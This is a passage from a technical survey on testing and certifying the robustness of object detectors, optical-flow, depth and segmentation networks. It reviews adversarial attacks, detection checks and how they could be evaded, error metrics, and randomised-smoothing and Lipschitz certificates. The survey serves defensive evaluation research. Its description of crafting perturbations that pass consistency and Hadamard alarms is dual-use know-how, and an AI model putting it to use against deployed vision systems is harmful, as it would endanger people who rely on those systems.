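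*A Large-scale Multiple-objective Method for Black-box Attack against Object Detection* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2022) addresses the replacement problem with GARSDC, an attack that removes correct boxes and promotes false ones at the same time. The theory is that false boxes keep new correct ones from appearing. GARSDC starts with perturbations computed on other detectors, then repeatedly combines and mutates the best of them. Across eight detectors, it lowered mAP by an average of 12.0 points more than PRFA did and needed fewer queries.

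### Checking whether the outputs fit together

A detector's many outputs can also help defend it, because an attack may leave them in an unlikely combination. A co-occurrence check compares the labels in a scene with how often such objects appear together. Suppose boats appear in 3% of training images and traffic lights in 4%. If the two were independent, both would appear in 0.12% of images. If both appear in only 0.006%, the pair is 20 times rarer than expected by chance, and a scene with both is suspicious. A spatial check does the same for position and size, and might flag a bus above the rooftops.

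Such checks work well against attacks that give objects arbitrary wrong labels. They work poorly against attacks that make an object vanish, because a street still looks ordinary without its one pedestrian. They also work poorly against attacks that add a fabricated car among real ones, because the resulting scene is just as plausible.

An attacker who knows of the check can also choose labels that pass it. Nguyen and colleagues describe two attacks, ADC and ZQA, that give objects new labels consistent with normal co-occurrence. ZQA estimates in advance which objects and labels are most likely to work and makes a single attempt. Another attack, CAT, also relabels "helper" objects that usually accompany the victim, so that the false labels across the scene are consistent with one another. The shared perturbation must then control more outputs, which should make the attack harder at a given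 radius. To measure how much harder, a convincing test of a co-occurrence check would compare the success of an attack that ignores the check with that of an attack that satisfies it.

Görnhardt, Bartels and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attack and Disturbance Detection by Hadamard-Coded Output Representations for Object Detection*, look for inconsistency within each prediction instead. They give each class a codeword of zeros and ones from a Hadamard matrix, in which any two codewords differ in exactly half of their bits. Their network predicts each bit separately, as a number between 0 and 1, rather than outputting class probabilities directly. Training doesn't force these bits to be consistent with each other, so an attack can push them into a combination that corresponds to no class or mixture of classes.

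To measure this, the method converts the predicted bits $h$ into provisional class values and finds the nearest valid set of probabilities:

$$\tilde{P} = \frac{1}{L}\,\check{H}^{\top}(2h-1), \qquad P^* = \arg\min_{P}\ \|P-\tilde{P}\|_2^2, \qquad e = P^*-\tilde{P}.$$

Here $L$ is the length of the codewords, $\check{H}$ contains the codewords with each 0 replaced by −1, and $P$ ranges over non-negative values that add up to 1. The size of $e$ measures the inconsistency.

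With four classes, the codewords are 1111, 1010, 1100 and 1001. If a network predicts exactly 1010, then $\tilde{P} = (0, 1, 0, 0)$, which is a valid distribution, so the error is zero. If an attack turns the third bit off, the prediction becomes 1000 and $\tilde{P} = (-0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5)$. The nearest valid probabilities are $(0, \tfrac13, \tfrac13, \tfrac13)$, and the absolute errors add up to 1. An ordinary softmax output always forms a valid distribution, so it can't reveal such a conflict.

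Uncertain predictions have larger errors even on clean images. The version that works best for detectors therefore learns from clean images how large an error to expect at each level of confidence, and raises its alarm score when the errors depart from that pattern. Görnhardt and colleagues tested it on Faster R-CNN with the four TOG attacks, at radii from 0.25/255 to 16/255. They report the area under the ROC curve, the probability that a random attacked image gets a higher alarm score than a random clean one (50% is chance level).

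| Disturbance | Hadamard method | Comparison of original and simplified images |
|---|---|---|
| TOG, untargeted | 93.9% | 81.0% |
| TOG, fabrication | 94.7% | 82.1% |
| TOG, mislabelling | 93.8% | 80.9% |
| TOG, vanishing | 70.6% | 83.5% |
| Gaussian noise | 50.2% | 34.6% |
| Salt-and-pepper noise | 51.2% | 63.4% |
| All together | 74.4% | 69.8% |

The method in the right-hand column runs the detector three times, on the original image and on smoothed or coarsened copies, and checks whether the outputs disagree. The Hadamard method needs only one run and loses little accuracy on clean images, with an AP of 40.4% compared with 41.0% for the ordinary network. Like co-occurrence checks, it does worst against vanishing attacks. The evidence for it is also weaker on DETR, where it scored 68.1% and a simple measure of the ordinary network's uncertainty scored 66.0%, a difference within the margins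 of error.

TOG doesn't account for the codewords, so this was not an adaptive test. Görnhardt and colleagues point out that every step of the decoding is differentiable, which helps with training but also helps an attacker. An adaptive attack could push the bits towards another complete codeword, from 1010 to 1100 in the example, while penalizing the size of $e$. Since codewords differ in half of their bits, the attack would have to change many bits consistently, which may require a larger radius. The main experiments don't include such an attack, and what happened to AARD is a good reason to run one before relying on the alarm.

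### No standard ensemble yet

Detectors don't seem to have an accepted equivalent of SEA. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) comes closest in breadth. It supports most well-known detectors and three datasets, and it stores results for others to reuse. The attacks described for it are FGSM, PGD and a close relative of PGD. It also includes image corruptions such as noise, but it doesn't appear to combine the attacks into a worst case for each image. In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) assembled 13 attacks and 11 defences for visible patches, not for small changes to the whole image. Two of their findings apply more widely. Adaptive attacks substantially bypassed existing defences, and the AP of the attacked object reflected a defence's performance better than its accuracy at spotting patches did.

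mAP makes it harder to build an ensemble of attacks because it ranks boxes from all images together, so a confident false box in one image lowers the precision for correct boxes in others. The most damaging attack for one image can therefore depend on the attacks chosen for the rest, as with pooled mIoU. The greedy search from SEA should also work here, since it requires only the stored boxes and confidences from each attack.

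Until a standard exists, a tester could run attacks with the untargeted, vanishing and fabrication losses, plus a classification loss summed over all candidates before NMS, and combine the results with those of that search. APGD with a few hundred steps is a sensible starting point, but the evidence for those settings comes from segmentation. The tester could check whether they are enough for the detector by repeating the attack on a sample of images with twice as many steps.

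## Testing optical flow and depth estimation

Depth and optical-flow networks predict numbers rather than classes, one per pixel for depth and two for flow. These predictions are almost never exactly right, so an attack can't change a pixel from correct to wrong, and testers can't report robust accuracy. They usually report an average distance instead, which a few very large errors can dominate.

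### End-point error

The end-point error at pixel $a$ is the distance between the predicted displacement $f_a$ and a reference displacement $g_a$. If a network predicts a shift of 3 pixels right and 4 down for something that didn't move, the error is 5 pixels. Testers usually report the average over all $N$ pixels:

$$\mathrm{AEE}(f,g) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_a \|f_a - g_a\|_2.$$

Very different kinds of damage can produce the same average:

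| Effect of the attack | Average error | Root-mean-square error | Pixels wrong by more than 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of pixels wrong by 50 | 5 | 15.8 | 10% |
| All pixels wrong by 5 | 5 | 5 | 100% |
| All pixels wrong by 2.9 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 0% |

End-point error has no upper limit at each pixel, so a small region can dominate the average, unlike in segmentation, where each pixel adds at most one error to the count. The KITTI driving benchmark therefore also reports the share of outliers, which are pixels whose error exceeds both 3 pixels and 5% of the true motion. This share misses widespread errors just below the threshold, as in the last row.

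An average error can also hide a large error on one object. *Consistent Semantic Attacks on Optical Flow* (2022) describes attacks that ruin the predicted motion of a vehicle and leave the rest of the flow looking reasonable. If the vehicle covers 2% of the image and its predicted motion is wrong by 30 pixels, the average error rises by only 0.6 pixels.

### Depth errors

With $d_a$ as the true depth and $\hat d_a$ as the prediction, the two most common depth errors are the absolute relative error and the root-mean-square error:

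$$\mathrm{AbsRel} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_a \frac{|\hat d_a - d_a|}{d_a}, \qquad \mathrm{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_a (\hat d_a - d_a)^2}.$$

Testers also report the share of pixels for which the larger of $\hat d_a/d_a$ and $d_a/\hat d_a$ is below 1.25. Suppose a pedestrian 10 metres away covers 2% of an image and everything else is 40 metres away. In the last row, the whole scene is 40 metres away.

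| Effect of the attack | AbsRel | RMSE | Pixels within a factor of 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every depth is 6% too large | 0.060 | 2.4 m | 100% |
| The pedestrian vanishes into the background | 0.060 | 4.2 m | 98% |
| A phantom object appears at 10 m over 2% of the image | 0.015 | 4.2 m | 98% |

An AbsRel of 0.060 would not look alarming, because *BadDepth* (2025), a study of hidden triggers planted during training, lists the same value for a model without a trigger. The phantom object also adds only a quarter as much to AbsRel as the vanished pedestrian. Relative error can't exceed 1 when a prediction is too near, but it has no upper limit when the prediction is too far. An attacker who maximises AbsRel will therefore tend to make objects appear farther away.

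Some depth networks predict only relative distances, and the tester rescales their output before scoring it. Rescaling would remove the uniform 6% error, so an attack on such a network should maximise the error that remains after rescaling.

### Imposing a chosen field

An untargeted attack maximises the distance from the true or the unattacked output. The choice of distance affects which pixels the attack concentrates on. The gradient of the end-point error with respect to the prediction has length 1 at every pixel, however large the error. The gradient of the squared error grows with the error, so a pixel that is wrong by 50 gets ten times the weight of one that is wrong by 5. The squared error therefore has the same drawback as cross-entropy in segmentation.

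In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses a complete output field, such as zero motion everywhere, and minimises the average distance between the model's output and that field. A huge error in one region can't improve this score. If the average distance is $D$, at most a share $D/s$ of the pixels can be $s$ or more away from the target, since a larger share would push the average above $D$. For example, if the average distance is 1.3 pixels, the predicted motion is 10 or more pixels from the target at no more than 13% of image locations. An average error of 1.3 pixels after an untargeted attack gives no similar guarantee about how much of the output was affected.

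The tester should also report the distance to the target before the attack, because the flow in a slow-moving scene is already close to a zero-motion target. As in segmentation, a failed targeted attack is only weak evidence of robustness.

### The perturbation-constrained flow attack

Early attacks on flow used visible patches. Ranjan, Janai and colleagues (2019), in *Attacking Optical Flow*, showed that a patch covering less than 1% of the image could spoil the flow far beyond its edges. Schmalfuss, Scholze and Bruhn (2022), in *A Perturbation-Constrained Adversarial Attack for Evaluating the Robustness of Optical Flow*, wanted a worst-case test instead. Their attack, PCFA, may change every pixel of both frames:

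$$\min_{\delta_1,\delta_2}\ \mathrm{AEE}(\check f, t) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|(\delta_1,\delta_2)\|_2 \le \varepsilon_2\sqrt{2NC}.$$

Here $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ are the perturbations of the two frames, $\check f$ is the attacked flow, $t$ is the target field and $C$ is the number of colour channels. The square root makes $\varepsilon_2$ the root-mean-square change per colour value. The usual setting, 0.005, corresponds to about 1.3/255. This is an ℓ2 limit, so it isn't comparable with the ℓ∞ radius in most segmentation tests. An attacker who changed only 0.1% of the colour values could change each of them by 40/255 and stay within the limit.

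PCFA turns the limit into a penalty that is zero within the limit and grows beyond it. It keeps colours valid by optimising a variable $w$ and setting each colour to $\tfrac12(\tanh w + 1)$, which always lies between 0 and 1. It takes 20 steps of L-BFGS, an optimiser that uses past gradients to estimate the curvature of the loss.

The choice of loss matters as much here as in segmentation. Schmalfuss and colleagues attacked RAFT, an accurate flow network, on KITTI with zero motion as the target. Minimising the end-point error brought the flow to an average of 3.54 pixels from the target, while the squared error left it at 7.46. Cosine similarity, which earlier flow attacks had used, gives no gradient when the target is zero, so the flow stayed 32.37 pixels away, the average length of the unattacked motion. When the target was the reversed flow, the cosine loss moved the flow further from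 the target, from about 64.7 pixels to 86.0, because it controls only the direction of the motion, not its length.

The group measures attack strength as the distance from the attacked flow to the target, and robustness as the distance from the attacked flow to the unattacked one. It avoids comparing with the true flow because this would mix robustness with accuracy, and because changing the frames also changes their true motion in an unknown way. For example, suppose the target is zero motion. An attacker who can change both frames by 8/255 can make them identical wherever they differ by at most 16/255, and a network that then outputs zero motion is correct. A successful attack on plain road or sky may therefore be weak evidence about the network's robustness.

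Schrodi, Saikia and Brox (2022), in *Towards Understanding Adversarial Robustness of Optical Flow Networks*, give a related explanation for the success of patches. They trace it to poor choices in network design combined with the aperture problem, which is that a small window on a scene often doesn't determine how the scene is moving. Correcting those choices made networks robust to patches, but targeted white-box attacks could still push the flow towards any chosen output.

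### CosPGD on flow

In a targeted attack, CosPGD weights each pixel's loss by one minus the cosine between prediction and target. To apply this to flow, Agnihotri and colleagues first pass the two displacement components through a softmax, and do the same with the target. This has an odd consequence, because the softmax of two numbers depends only on their difference. With zero motion as the target, the weights are:

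| Predicted motion (right, down) | Distance to target | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0.09 |
| (10, 0) | 10 | 0.29 |
| (10, 10) | 14.1 | 0 |

The first two rows show the intended effect, which is to give less weight to pixels that have nearly reached the target. The third pixel is the furthest away, but the published formula gives it no weight. The formula does not work for depth, because the softmax of a single number is always 1 and every pixel in a targeted attack would have a weight of zero. An implementation for depth or stereo has to normalise the output in some other way.

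The weighting still helped on optical flow. Agnihotri and colleagues attacked RAFT at a radius of about 8/255, with zero motion as the target. The table gives the average distance in pixels between the predicted flow and the target on KITTI and on the "final" version of Sintel, an animated film with known motion.

| Steps | KITTI, PGD | KITTI, CosPGD | Sintel, PGD | Sintel, CosPGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
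| 5 | 14.4 | 14.3 | 5.6 | 5.2 |
| 10 | 10.5 | 9.0 | 3.1 | 2.6 |
| 20 | 8.1 | 6.5 | 2.5 | 1.6 |
| 40 | 7.3 | 4.8 | 2.6 | 1.3 |

Both attacks used the same optimiser, so the weighting explains the difference. But PGD got slightly worse on Sintel between 20 and 40 steps, which suggests that its fixed step, about a third of the radius, was too large. An adaptive step might have closed part of the gap.

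In untargeted attacks, CosPGD and PGD produced almost the same average error, but CosPGD produced a smaller share of outliers. Agnihotri and colleagues interpret this as a sign that CosPGD spreads moderate changes over more pixels, but the scores alone don't support that. If two attacks have the same average error, well above 3 pixels, the one with fewer outliers must have larger errors on those outliers, on average. The group's maps of four example images are more direct evidence, but a plot of how many pixels exceed each error size would show whether they are right. They made such a plot for the targeted attack on KITTI, and it shows that CosPGD brought more pixels close to the target.

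Their comparison with PCFA under an ℓ2 limit is hard to interpret because both attacks nearly failed, so it can't show which is stronger. Both left RAFT about 29 pixels from zero motion on KITTI, whereas Schmalfuss and colleagues had reached 3.54. These results look more like those of a universal perturbation, which left RAFT 28.9 pixels away in the original PCFA tests.

### Are accurate flow networks less robust?

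Schmalfuss and colleagues ranked five networks by accuracy and by robustness to PCFA, and found that the more accurate networks were less robust. RAFT and its relative GMA were accurate, but their predicted flow changed a lot under attack. The predictions of SpyNet, an older and much less accurate network, changed least. The group concluded that there is a trade-off between accuracy and robustness in flow networks.

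The KITTI half of this result has a problem, because how far each network's flow shifted depends mainly on how much motion the network predicted before the attack. A version of the attack with the same perturbation limit left all five networks between 3.2 and 4.5 pixels from zero motion, so it erased most of the motion they had predicted. RAFT's unattacked motion averaged 32.4 pixels. In later tests by Agnihotri and colleagues, SpyNet's attacked flow on KITTI was 9.0 pixels from zero and 5.3 from its unattacked flow, so its unattacked motion averaged at most 14.3 pixels, less than half of RAFT's average. Dividing each network's shift by the length of its unattacked motion would make the comparison fairer.

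The Sintel half is stronger because, by similar arithmetic, SpyNet and RAFT estimate motions of about the same length there when not attacked. Schmalfuss and colleagues also trained universal perturbations for each network on Sintel. These moved RAFT's flow by 8.4 pixels and SpyNet's by 2.1.

Agnihotri and colleagues got the reverse result on Sintel. Their version of PCFA moved SpyNet's output by 5.0 pixels and RAFT's by 0.5. The attack may have failed on RAFT, so the smaller change doesn't establish that RAFT is safer. But the results show that a ranking of flow networks can depend on how well someone ran the attack.

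*FlowBench* (Agnihotri, Caspary and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison to 57 sets of trained weights on three datasets, with nine attacks and 23 image corruptions such as noise and blur. It consistently found that methods with state-of-the-art accuracy lacked reliability and the ability to generalise. This confirms that accuracy doesn't guarantee robustness, but it doesn't show that accuracy reduces robustness. Accuracy seems to help against corruptions, which involve no attacker. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Optical Flow Estimation to Corruptions* (2024) found that a model's absolute robustness to them depended heavily on its accuracy.

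### Tests of stereo and depth networks

A stereo network compares the views of two cameras and predicts the disparity, the horizontal shift of each pixel between them. Depth is proportional to one divided by disparity, so an average disparity error can hide large errors in distance. If a disparity of 40 pixels means 10 metres and one of 4 pixels means 100 metres, an attack that lowers both by one pixel changes the estimated distances to 10.3 metres and 133 metres.

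*DispBench* (2025) provides a standard tool for testing disparity estimation networks, which previously lacked one. It supports FGSM, PGD, APGD and CosPGD, as well as common corruptions, on two datasets. The paper reports that artificial corruptions of computer-generated images don't represent real corruptions. *RobustSpring* (2025) covers corruptions for flow, stereo and scene flow (motion in three dimensions), but not attacks.

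Recent depth studies have moved away from small digital perturbations. *Evaluating Robustness of Monocular Depth Estimation with Procedural Scene Perturbations* (2025) uses generated scenes to change an object's pose, the camera, the materials or the lighting one at a time. This shows which kind of change causes an error, but it doesn't search for the worst case. *Projection-based Adversarial Attack using Physics-in-the-Loop Optimization for Monocular Depth Estimation* (Kusakabe, Hirose and colleagues, 2025) searches for damaging changes by projecting patterns of light onto a real object. An evolutionary algorithm proposes the patterns, and each is tested in the real scene, so the search accounts for the projector, the camera and any disturbances. The attack made parts of the object disappear from the predicted depth map. Neither study measures how much depth error a white-box attack can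 cause within a fixed radius, so neither gives a result comparable to the segmentation scores.

### What carries over from segmentation

Tests of flow and depth need long attacks too. On KITTI, the distance to the target under CosPGD fell by another quarter between 20 and 40 steps, so even 40 steps were too few. APGD needs only a loss and a gradient, so a tester can also use it without changes.

The masked losses don't carry over to optical flow and depth estimation, because they depend on knowing which pixels are already wrong. Agnihotri and colleagues adapted SegPGD to flow anyway, and after 40 steps on KITTI the predicted flow was 7.5 pixels from the target, slightly worse than with plain PGD. A tester could count a pixel as wrong when its error exceeds 3 pixels and mask it, but the loss wouldn't reward increasing the error any further. This works for a test that counts outliers, but not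 for one that reports the average error.

Combining attacks is easier in optical flow and depth estimation than in segmentation. Each image adds a separate term to the average end-point error, so the tester can keep the most damaging result for each image without the greedy search that pooled mIoU requires. The same is true of AbsRel and RMSE.

Optical flow and depth estimation have no accuracy that should fall to zero, so they need a different check for gradient masking. The tester can raise the perturbation limit until the output should match the target. Using PCFA, Schmalfuss and colleagues brought the output close to several different target fields at $\varepsilon_2 = 0.1$. If a defended network's output stays far from every target at that size, the tester should suspect that the attack is too weak before crediting the defence.

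## Proving how many outputs an attack cannot change

An attack gives an upper bound on a model's robust accuracy, and a certificate gives a lower bound. If 70% of pixels are still correct after an attack, and a certificate proves that 50% stay correct under any allowed attack, the robust accuracy is between 50% and 70%.

The most direct way to prove this is to calculate how far each layer's output can move, but this doesn't scale. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (Massena, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) notes that even the leading verification competitions include only simple segmentation networks with under a million parameters. Most certificates for larger models use random noise instead.

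### Randomised smoothing for one label

Randomised smoothing turns an ordinary classifier into a new one that takes a vote. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every colour value (on a scale from 0 to 1), classifies many noisy copies of the image and returns the most common class. Let $p$ be the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning class. If $p$ is above 1/2, no perturbation with a total length (ℓ2 norm) below

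$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can change the winner. Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, so $\Phi^{-1}(0.95) = 1.645$. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved this formula in 2019.

A perturbation shifts all the noisy copies together. A shift of length $r$ does the most harm when the boundary of the winning class is a flat plane perpendicular to the shift. The probability of that class then falls from $p$ to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p) - r/\sigma)$, which reaches 1/2 at the radius $r = \sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$. With $\sigma = 0.25$, this radius is 0.17 for $p = 0.75$ and 0.41 for $p = 0.95$. More noise increases the radius for a given $p$, but it also makes the copies harder to classify, which lowers $p$.

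Nobody can compute $p$ exactly for a deep network, so the tester estimates a lower limit from samples. If 100 noisy copies all get the same class, $p$ is at least 0.933 with 99.9% confidence, and the radius is 0.375. If 100,000 copies agree, the radius rises to 0.95. But certifying the 50,000 ImageNet validation images with up to 100,000 samples each takes over 1,500 GPU-hours, according to *RRISE* (2026).

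The guarantee therefore has a small chance $\alpha$ of being false, which the tester chooses in advance. It applies only to the voting classifier, so it doesn't cover a system that runs the original network on its own.

### What changes with two million pixels

The formula fails when a complete segmentation is treated as a single class, because a change at any one pixel makes a different class and noise nearly always changes a few pixels. A tester can instead certify each pixel separately, but each pixel's guarantee then has its own chance of being false. A full-size Cityscapes image has 2,097,152 pixels, so with $\alpha = 0.001$ for each, up to about 2,100 guarantees per image could be false on average.

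Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing*, solved this with a method called SegCertify, which abstains on unstable pixels. The tester chooses a threshold $\tau$, such as 0.75, and the method then works as follows:

1. Segment 10 noisy copies of the image and note the most common class at each pixel.
2. Segment another 100 copies and count how often each pixel gets that class.
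3. For each pixel, calculate the probability of a count at least this high if the class's true probability were only $\tau$. This is the pixel's p-value.
4. Correct for the number of tests, and abstain on every pixel whose p-value is too large.

All the remaining pixels get the same radius, $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(\tau)$. With probability at least $1-\alpha$, every one of these guarantees holds.

The simplest correction, Bonferroni, divides $\alpha$ by the number of pixels, $N$. With $\tau = 0.75$ and $\alpha = 0.001$, a single label passes the test if 89 of 100 copies agree, but with this correction each pixel in a Cityscapes image needs 98. SegCertify uses the slightly more lenient Holm correction, which compares the smallest p-value with $\alpha/N$, the next with $\alpha/(N-1)$ and so on, and stops at the first failure. Compared with Bonferroni, Holm reduced abstentions by at most 0.3 percentage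 points in most settings and by 1.7 in one.

The correction also limits how high the threshold can be. The p-value is lowest when all $n$ copies agree, and it is then $\tau^n$. For $\tau = 0.95$, it takes 419 copies to get the p-value below $0.001/2{,}097{,}152$, so Fischer's group used 500. With 300 copies, no pixel can pass once $\tau$ exceeds about 0.93. This agrees with their experiments, in which certified accuracy fell gradually up to 0.92 and then collapsed.

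The table shows results for 100 Cityscapes images. The network, HRNetV2, was trained with noise of 0.25 and ran on images at full, half or quarter width and height. Abstentions count as errors in the accuracy.

| Scale | Noise σ | Certified radius (ℓ2) | Certified accuracy | mIoU | Abstentions | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.25 | 0.17 | 88% | 59% | 11% | 93 |
| Full | 0.50 | 0.34 | 34% | 6% | 40% | 92 |
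| Half | 0.25 | 0.17 | 88% | 54% | 6% | 76 |
| Half | 0.50 | 0.34 | 86% | 54% | 10% | 76 |
| Quarter | 0.25 | 0.41 | 83% | 42% | 11% | 229 |
| Quarter | 0.50 | 0.82 | 77% | 38% | 20% | 230 |

The smaller scales do better at $\sigma = 0.50$ because shrinking a noisy image averages neighbouring pixels, which removes some of the noise. An ordinary HRNetV2 at full scale has an accuracy of 97% and an mIoU of 81%, and takes half a second. Certification therefore lowers accuracy by 9 points but mIoU by 22. Results were much worse on Pascal Context, which has 59 classes of varied objects. Certified accuracy on that dataset was 55% at a radius of 0.17 and 10% at 0.82.

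The guarantee is also a little weaker than the paper's theorem suggests. The proof shows that a certified pixel's most likely class stays the same under attack, but not that the class's probability stays above $\tau$. An attack within the radius can't give the pixel a wrong label, but it could lower the probability from 0.76 to just over 0.5, and SegCertify would then abstain on the attacked image.

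Later work tries to reduce the abstentions. *Adaptive Hierarchical Certification for Segmentation using Randomized Smoothing* (2024) certifies a broader class, such as "vehicle", where the network's predictions vary between narrower ones. *Towards Better Certified Segmentation via Diffusion Models* (2023) removes the noise with a diffusion model before segmenting the image.

### Why adding up per-pixel certificates undercounts

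SegCertify counts the pixels that pass individually. This treats each pixel as if the attacker could choose a different perturbation for it, so by the shared-perturbation inequality the count can be lower than the number of pixels that survive any single attack. A collective certificate is meant to close this gap.

Let $H_a$ be the set of altered images on which pixel $a$ provably keeps its label $\hat y_a$. Then, with every minimum taken over the altered images $x'$ within the limit,

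$$\min_{x'} \sum_a \mathbf{1}\big[f_a(x') = \hat y_a\big] \;\ge\; \min_{x'} \sum_a \mathbf{1}\big[x' \in H_a\big] \;\ge\; \sum_a \min_{x'} \mathbf{1}\big[x' \in H_a\big].$$

The left side is the true number of pixels that survive, the middle is the collective certificate and the right is the simple count. If the tester knows only a radius for each pixel, the collective certificate equals the simple count, because a perturbation of length 1 in any direction exceeds every radius below 1 at the same time. To get a better bound, the tester also needs to know which parts of the image affect which pixels.

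*Collective Robustness Certificates* (2023), which Schuchardt, Bojchevski and Günnemann first presented in 2021, uses receptive fields for this. The method was developed for graphs, but the idea carries over to images. Only the part of a perturbation that falls inside an output's receptive field can affect that output. Suppose the attacker has a total length of 1 to spend on an image with three regions, and the model has five output pixels:

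| Pixel | Regions it depends on | Certified radius | Radius squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Left | 0.8 | 0.64 |
| B | Left and middle | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| C | Middle | 0.8 | 0.64 |
| D | Right | 0.7 | 0.49 |
| E | Right | 1.2 | 1.44 |

The simple count certifies only pixel E, because the other four radii are below 1. But the squared lengths of the changes in the three regions must add up to at most 1. A squared length of 0.81 in the left region may flip A and B, and the same amount in the middle may flip B and C. Either change leaves 0.19, which is too little to flip another pixel. Flipping A and C takes 1.28, and flipping A and D takes 1.13, so both exceed the limit. No perturbation can flip more than two pixels, so the collective certificate guarantees three of the five pixels instead of one.

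Most segmentation networks are not this local, since each pixel depends at least slightly on the whole image. Schuchardt, Wollschläger and colleagues (2022), in *Localized Randomized Smoothing for Collective Robustness Certification*, therefore divide the image into a grid and smooth each cell's output with its own noise pattern, weak nearby and strong far away. If $s_d$ is the standard deviation of the noise on colour value $d$, a pixel provably keeps its label as long as

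$$\sum_d \frac{\delta_d^2}{s_d^2} < \big(\Phi^{-1}(p)\big)^2.$$

With noise of 0.15 in a pixel's own cell, 1.0 in the most distant cell and $p = 0.95$, a perturbation needs a length of 0.25 to break the guarantee if it is confined to the pixel's own cell, and 1.64 if it is confined to the most distant cell.

The tester then has to find the worst way to divide the attacker's budget among the cells. If $b_d = \delta_d^2$ is the budget spent on colour value $d$, and $t_a$ is 1 if pixel $a$ survives and 0 otherwise, the problem is

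$$\min_{b,\,t}\ \sum_a t_a \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_d \frac{b_d}{s_{ad}^2} \ge (1-t_a)\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_a)\big)^2 \ \text{for every } a, \qquad \sum_d b_d \le \varepsilon^2,$$

where $s_{ad}$ is the noise on value $d$ in pixel $a$'s pattern. Letting $t_a$ take any value between 0 and 1 turns this into an ordinary linear program, which is much faster to solve. The result can only get smaller, so it is still a valid guarantee. Grouping pixels by cell and rounding their certificates to a few levels keeps the program small.

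On 100 PASCAL VOC images, the simple count of these certificates dropped to zero beyond a length of 0.45, while the linear program still certified some pixels at 1.15. In another setting, with a 3-by-5 grid, localised smoothing achieved an mIoU 6.1 points higher than uniform noise at about the same average certified radius (0.25 compared with 0.24).

However, each of the fifteen cells needs its own set of noisy images. SegCertify did better over most of the range when Schuchardt and colleagues gave it the same total of 153,600 samples. Localised smoothing kept its advantage only for some of the more accurate models. The network was local enough for the collective certificate to help, but usually not local enough to make up for having fewer samples per pixel.

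### A certificate from one forward pass

Massena and colleagues avoid sampling by limiting how fast the network's output can change. A network is $L$-Lipschitz if changing the image by a perturbation of length $\varepsilon$ changes the full set of class scores by at most $L\varepsilon$. They build this limit into every layer during training.

Suppose the top two scores at a pixel differ by a margin $M$. The smallest change that flips the pixel lowers the top score by $M/2$ and raises the other by $M/2$, which is a change of length $M/\sqrt2$. The pixel's certified radius is therefore $M/(\sqrt2\,L)$. Flipping several pixels requires changing the scores at each one, and the squared lengths of these changes add up. The tester can therefore add up the squared radii, starting with the smallest, and stop before the sum exceeds $\varepsilon^2$. No attack can flip more pixels than the number included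 in this sum.

This is also a collective certificate, but it limits the total change in the output instead of using the location of the change in the image. If the five radii in the earlier example came from such a network, flipping D would use 0.49 of the budget and flipping any second pixel would exceed it, so four of the five pixels would be safe.

The table compares this certificate with SegCertify on Cityscapes images of 1024 by 1024 pixels. SegCertify ran on an ordinary network of the same architecture, trained with noise.

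| Limit (ℓ2) | Method | Forward passes | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Lipschitz | 1 | 81.8% |
| 0.1 | SegCertify | 60 | 53.5% |
| 0.1 | SegCertify | 80 | 83.1% |
| 0.17 | Lipschitz | 1 | 77.3% |
| 0.17 | SegCertify | 60 | 38.9% |
| 0.17 | SegCertify | 120 | 84.8% |

The Lipschitz certificate takes about 0.1 seconds per image, and SegCertify takes about a minute. SegCertify does badly with 60 passes because it can't prove a probability above about 0.71 from so few samples, even if they all give the same result. Certifying a radius of 0.17 then requires noise above 0.31, which spoils the segmentation. With 120 passes, SegCertify clearly does better than the Lipschitz certificate.

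Massena and colleagues also certified the IoU of the "person" class, which was 47.4% without an attack. The guaranteed IoU was 31.8% at a limit of 0.01, 11.4% at 0.05 and 3.8% at 0.1. A certificate that covers over 80% of the pixels in a street scene may therefore guarantee almost nothing about its pedestrians, since the attacker can use the whole allowed perturbation against them. On a dataset of endoscopy images, their certificate for a limit of 0.1 guaranteed that an attack could hide at most 61% of the polyp pixels.

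Two other recent methods also try to reduce the computation that certificates require, but they offer a different kind of guarantee. *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (2025) applies conformal inference to segmentation, and *RRISE* applies it to classifiers, together with a small network that predicts the result of the vote. Conformal inference measures errors on a calibration set and gives a limit that holds with high probability for new cases drawn in the same way. If the calibration cases are random perturbations, this guarantee is weaker than one that covers every perturbation, because an attacker doesn't choose perturbations at random.

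### Certificates for object detectors

A detector's box coordinates are numbers, so there is no majority to count. Chiang, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Detection as Regression*, take the median of each coordinate over many noisy copies. If an attacker can move the image by a length $\varepsilon$, the median after the attack lies between two percentiles of the coordinate before the attack:

$$\Phi\Big(-\frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}\Big) \quad \text{and} \quad \Phi\Big(\frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}\Big).$$

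For $\varepsilon = 0.36$ and $\sigma = 0.25$, these are the 7.5th and 92.5th percentiles. If the model places the left edge of a car between 495 and 505 pixels in 85% of the noisy copies, and the rest are split equally above and below that range, no attack within the limit can move the median outside it.

The mean gives a much weaker guarantee because a few extreme values can shift it. If the coordinate can be anywhere from 0 to 1,000 and its mean is 500, the corresponding bound guarantees only that the mean stays between 75 and 925, no matter how closely the noisy copies agree.

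The certificate treats the class label as a fifth coordinate, which must be the same at both percentiles. For the box, the tester tries all 16 combinations of the lowest and highest values of its four edges and takes the one with the lowest IoU. Suppose a predicted box exactly matches a 100 by 100 pixel object, and each edge can move by at most 10 pixels. The worst case is an 80 by 80 box, with an IoU of 0.64, so the detection still counts as correct at a threshold of 0.5. If each edge can move by 20 pixels, the worst IoU is 0.36 and the certificate fails.

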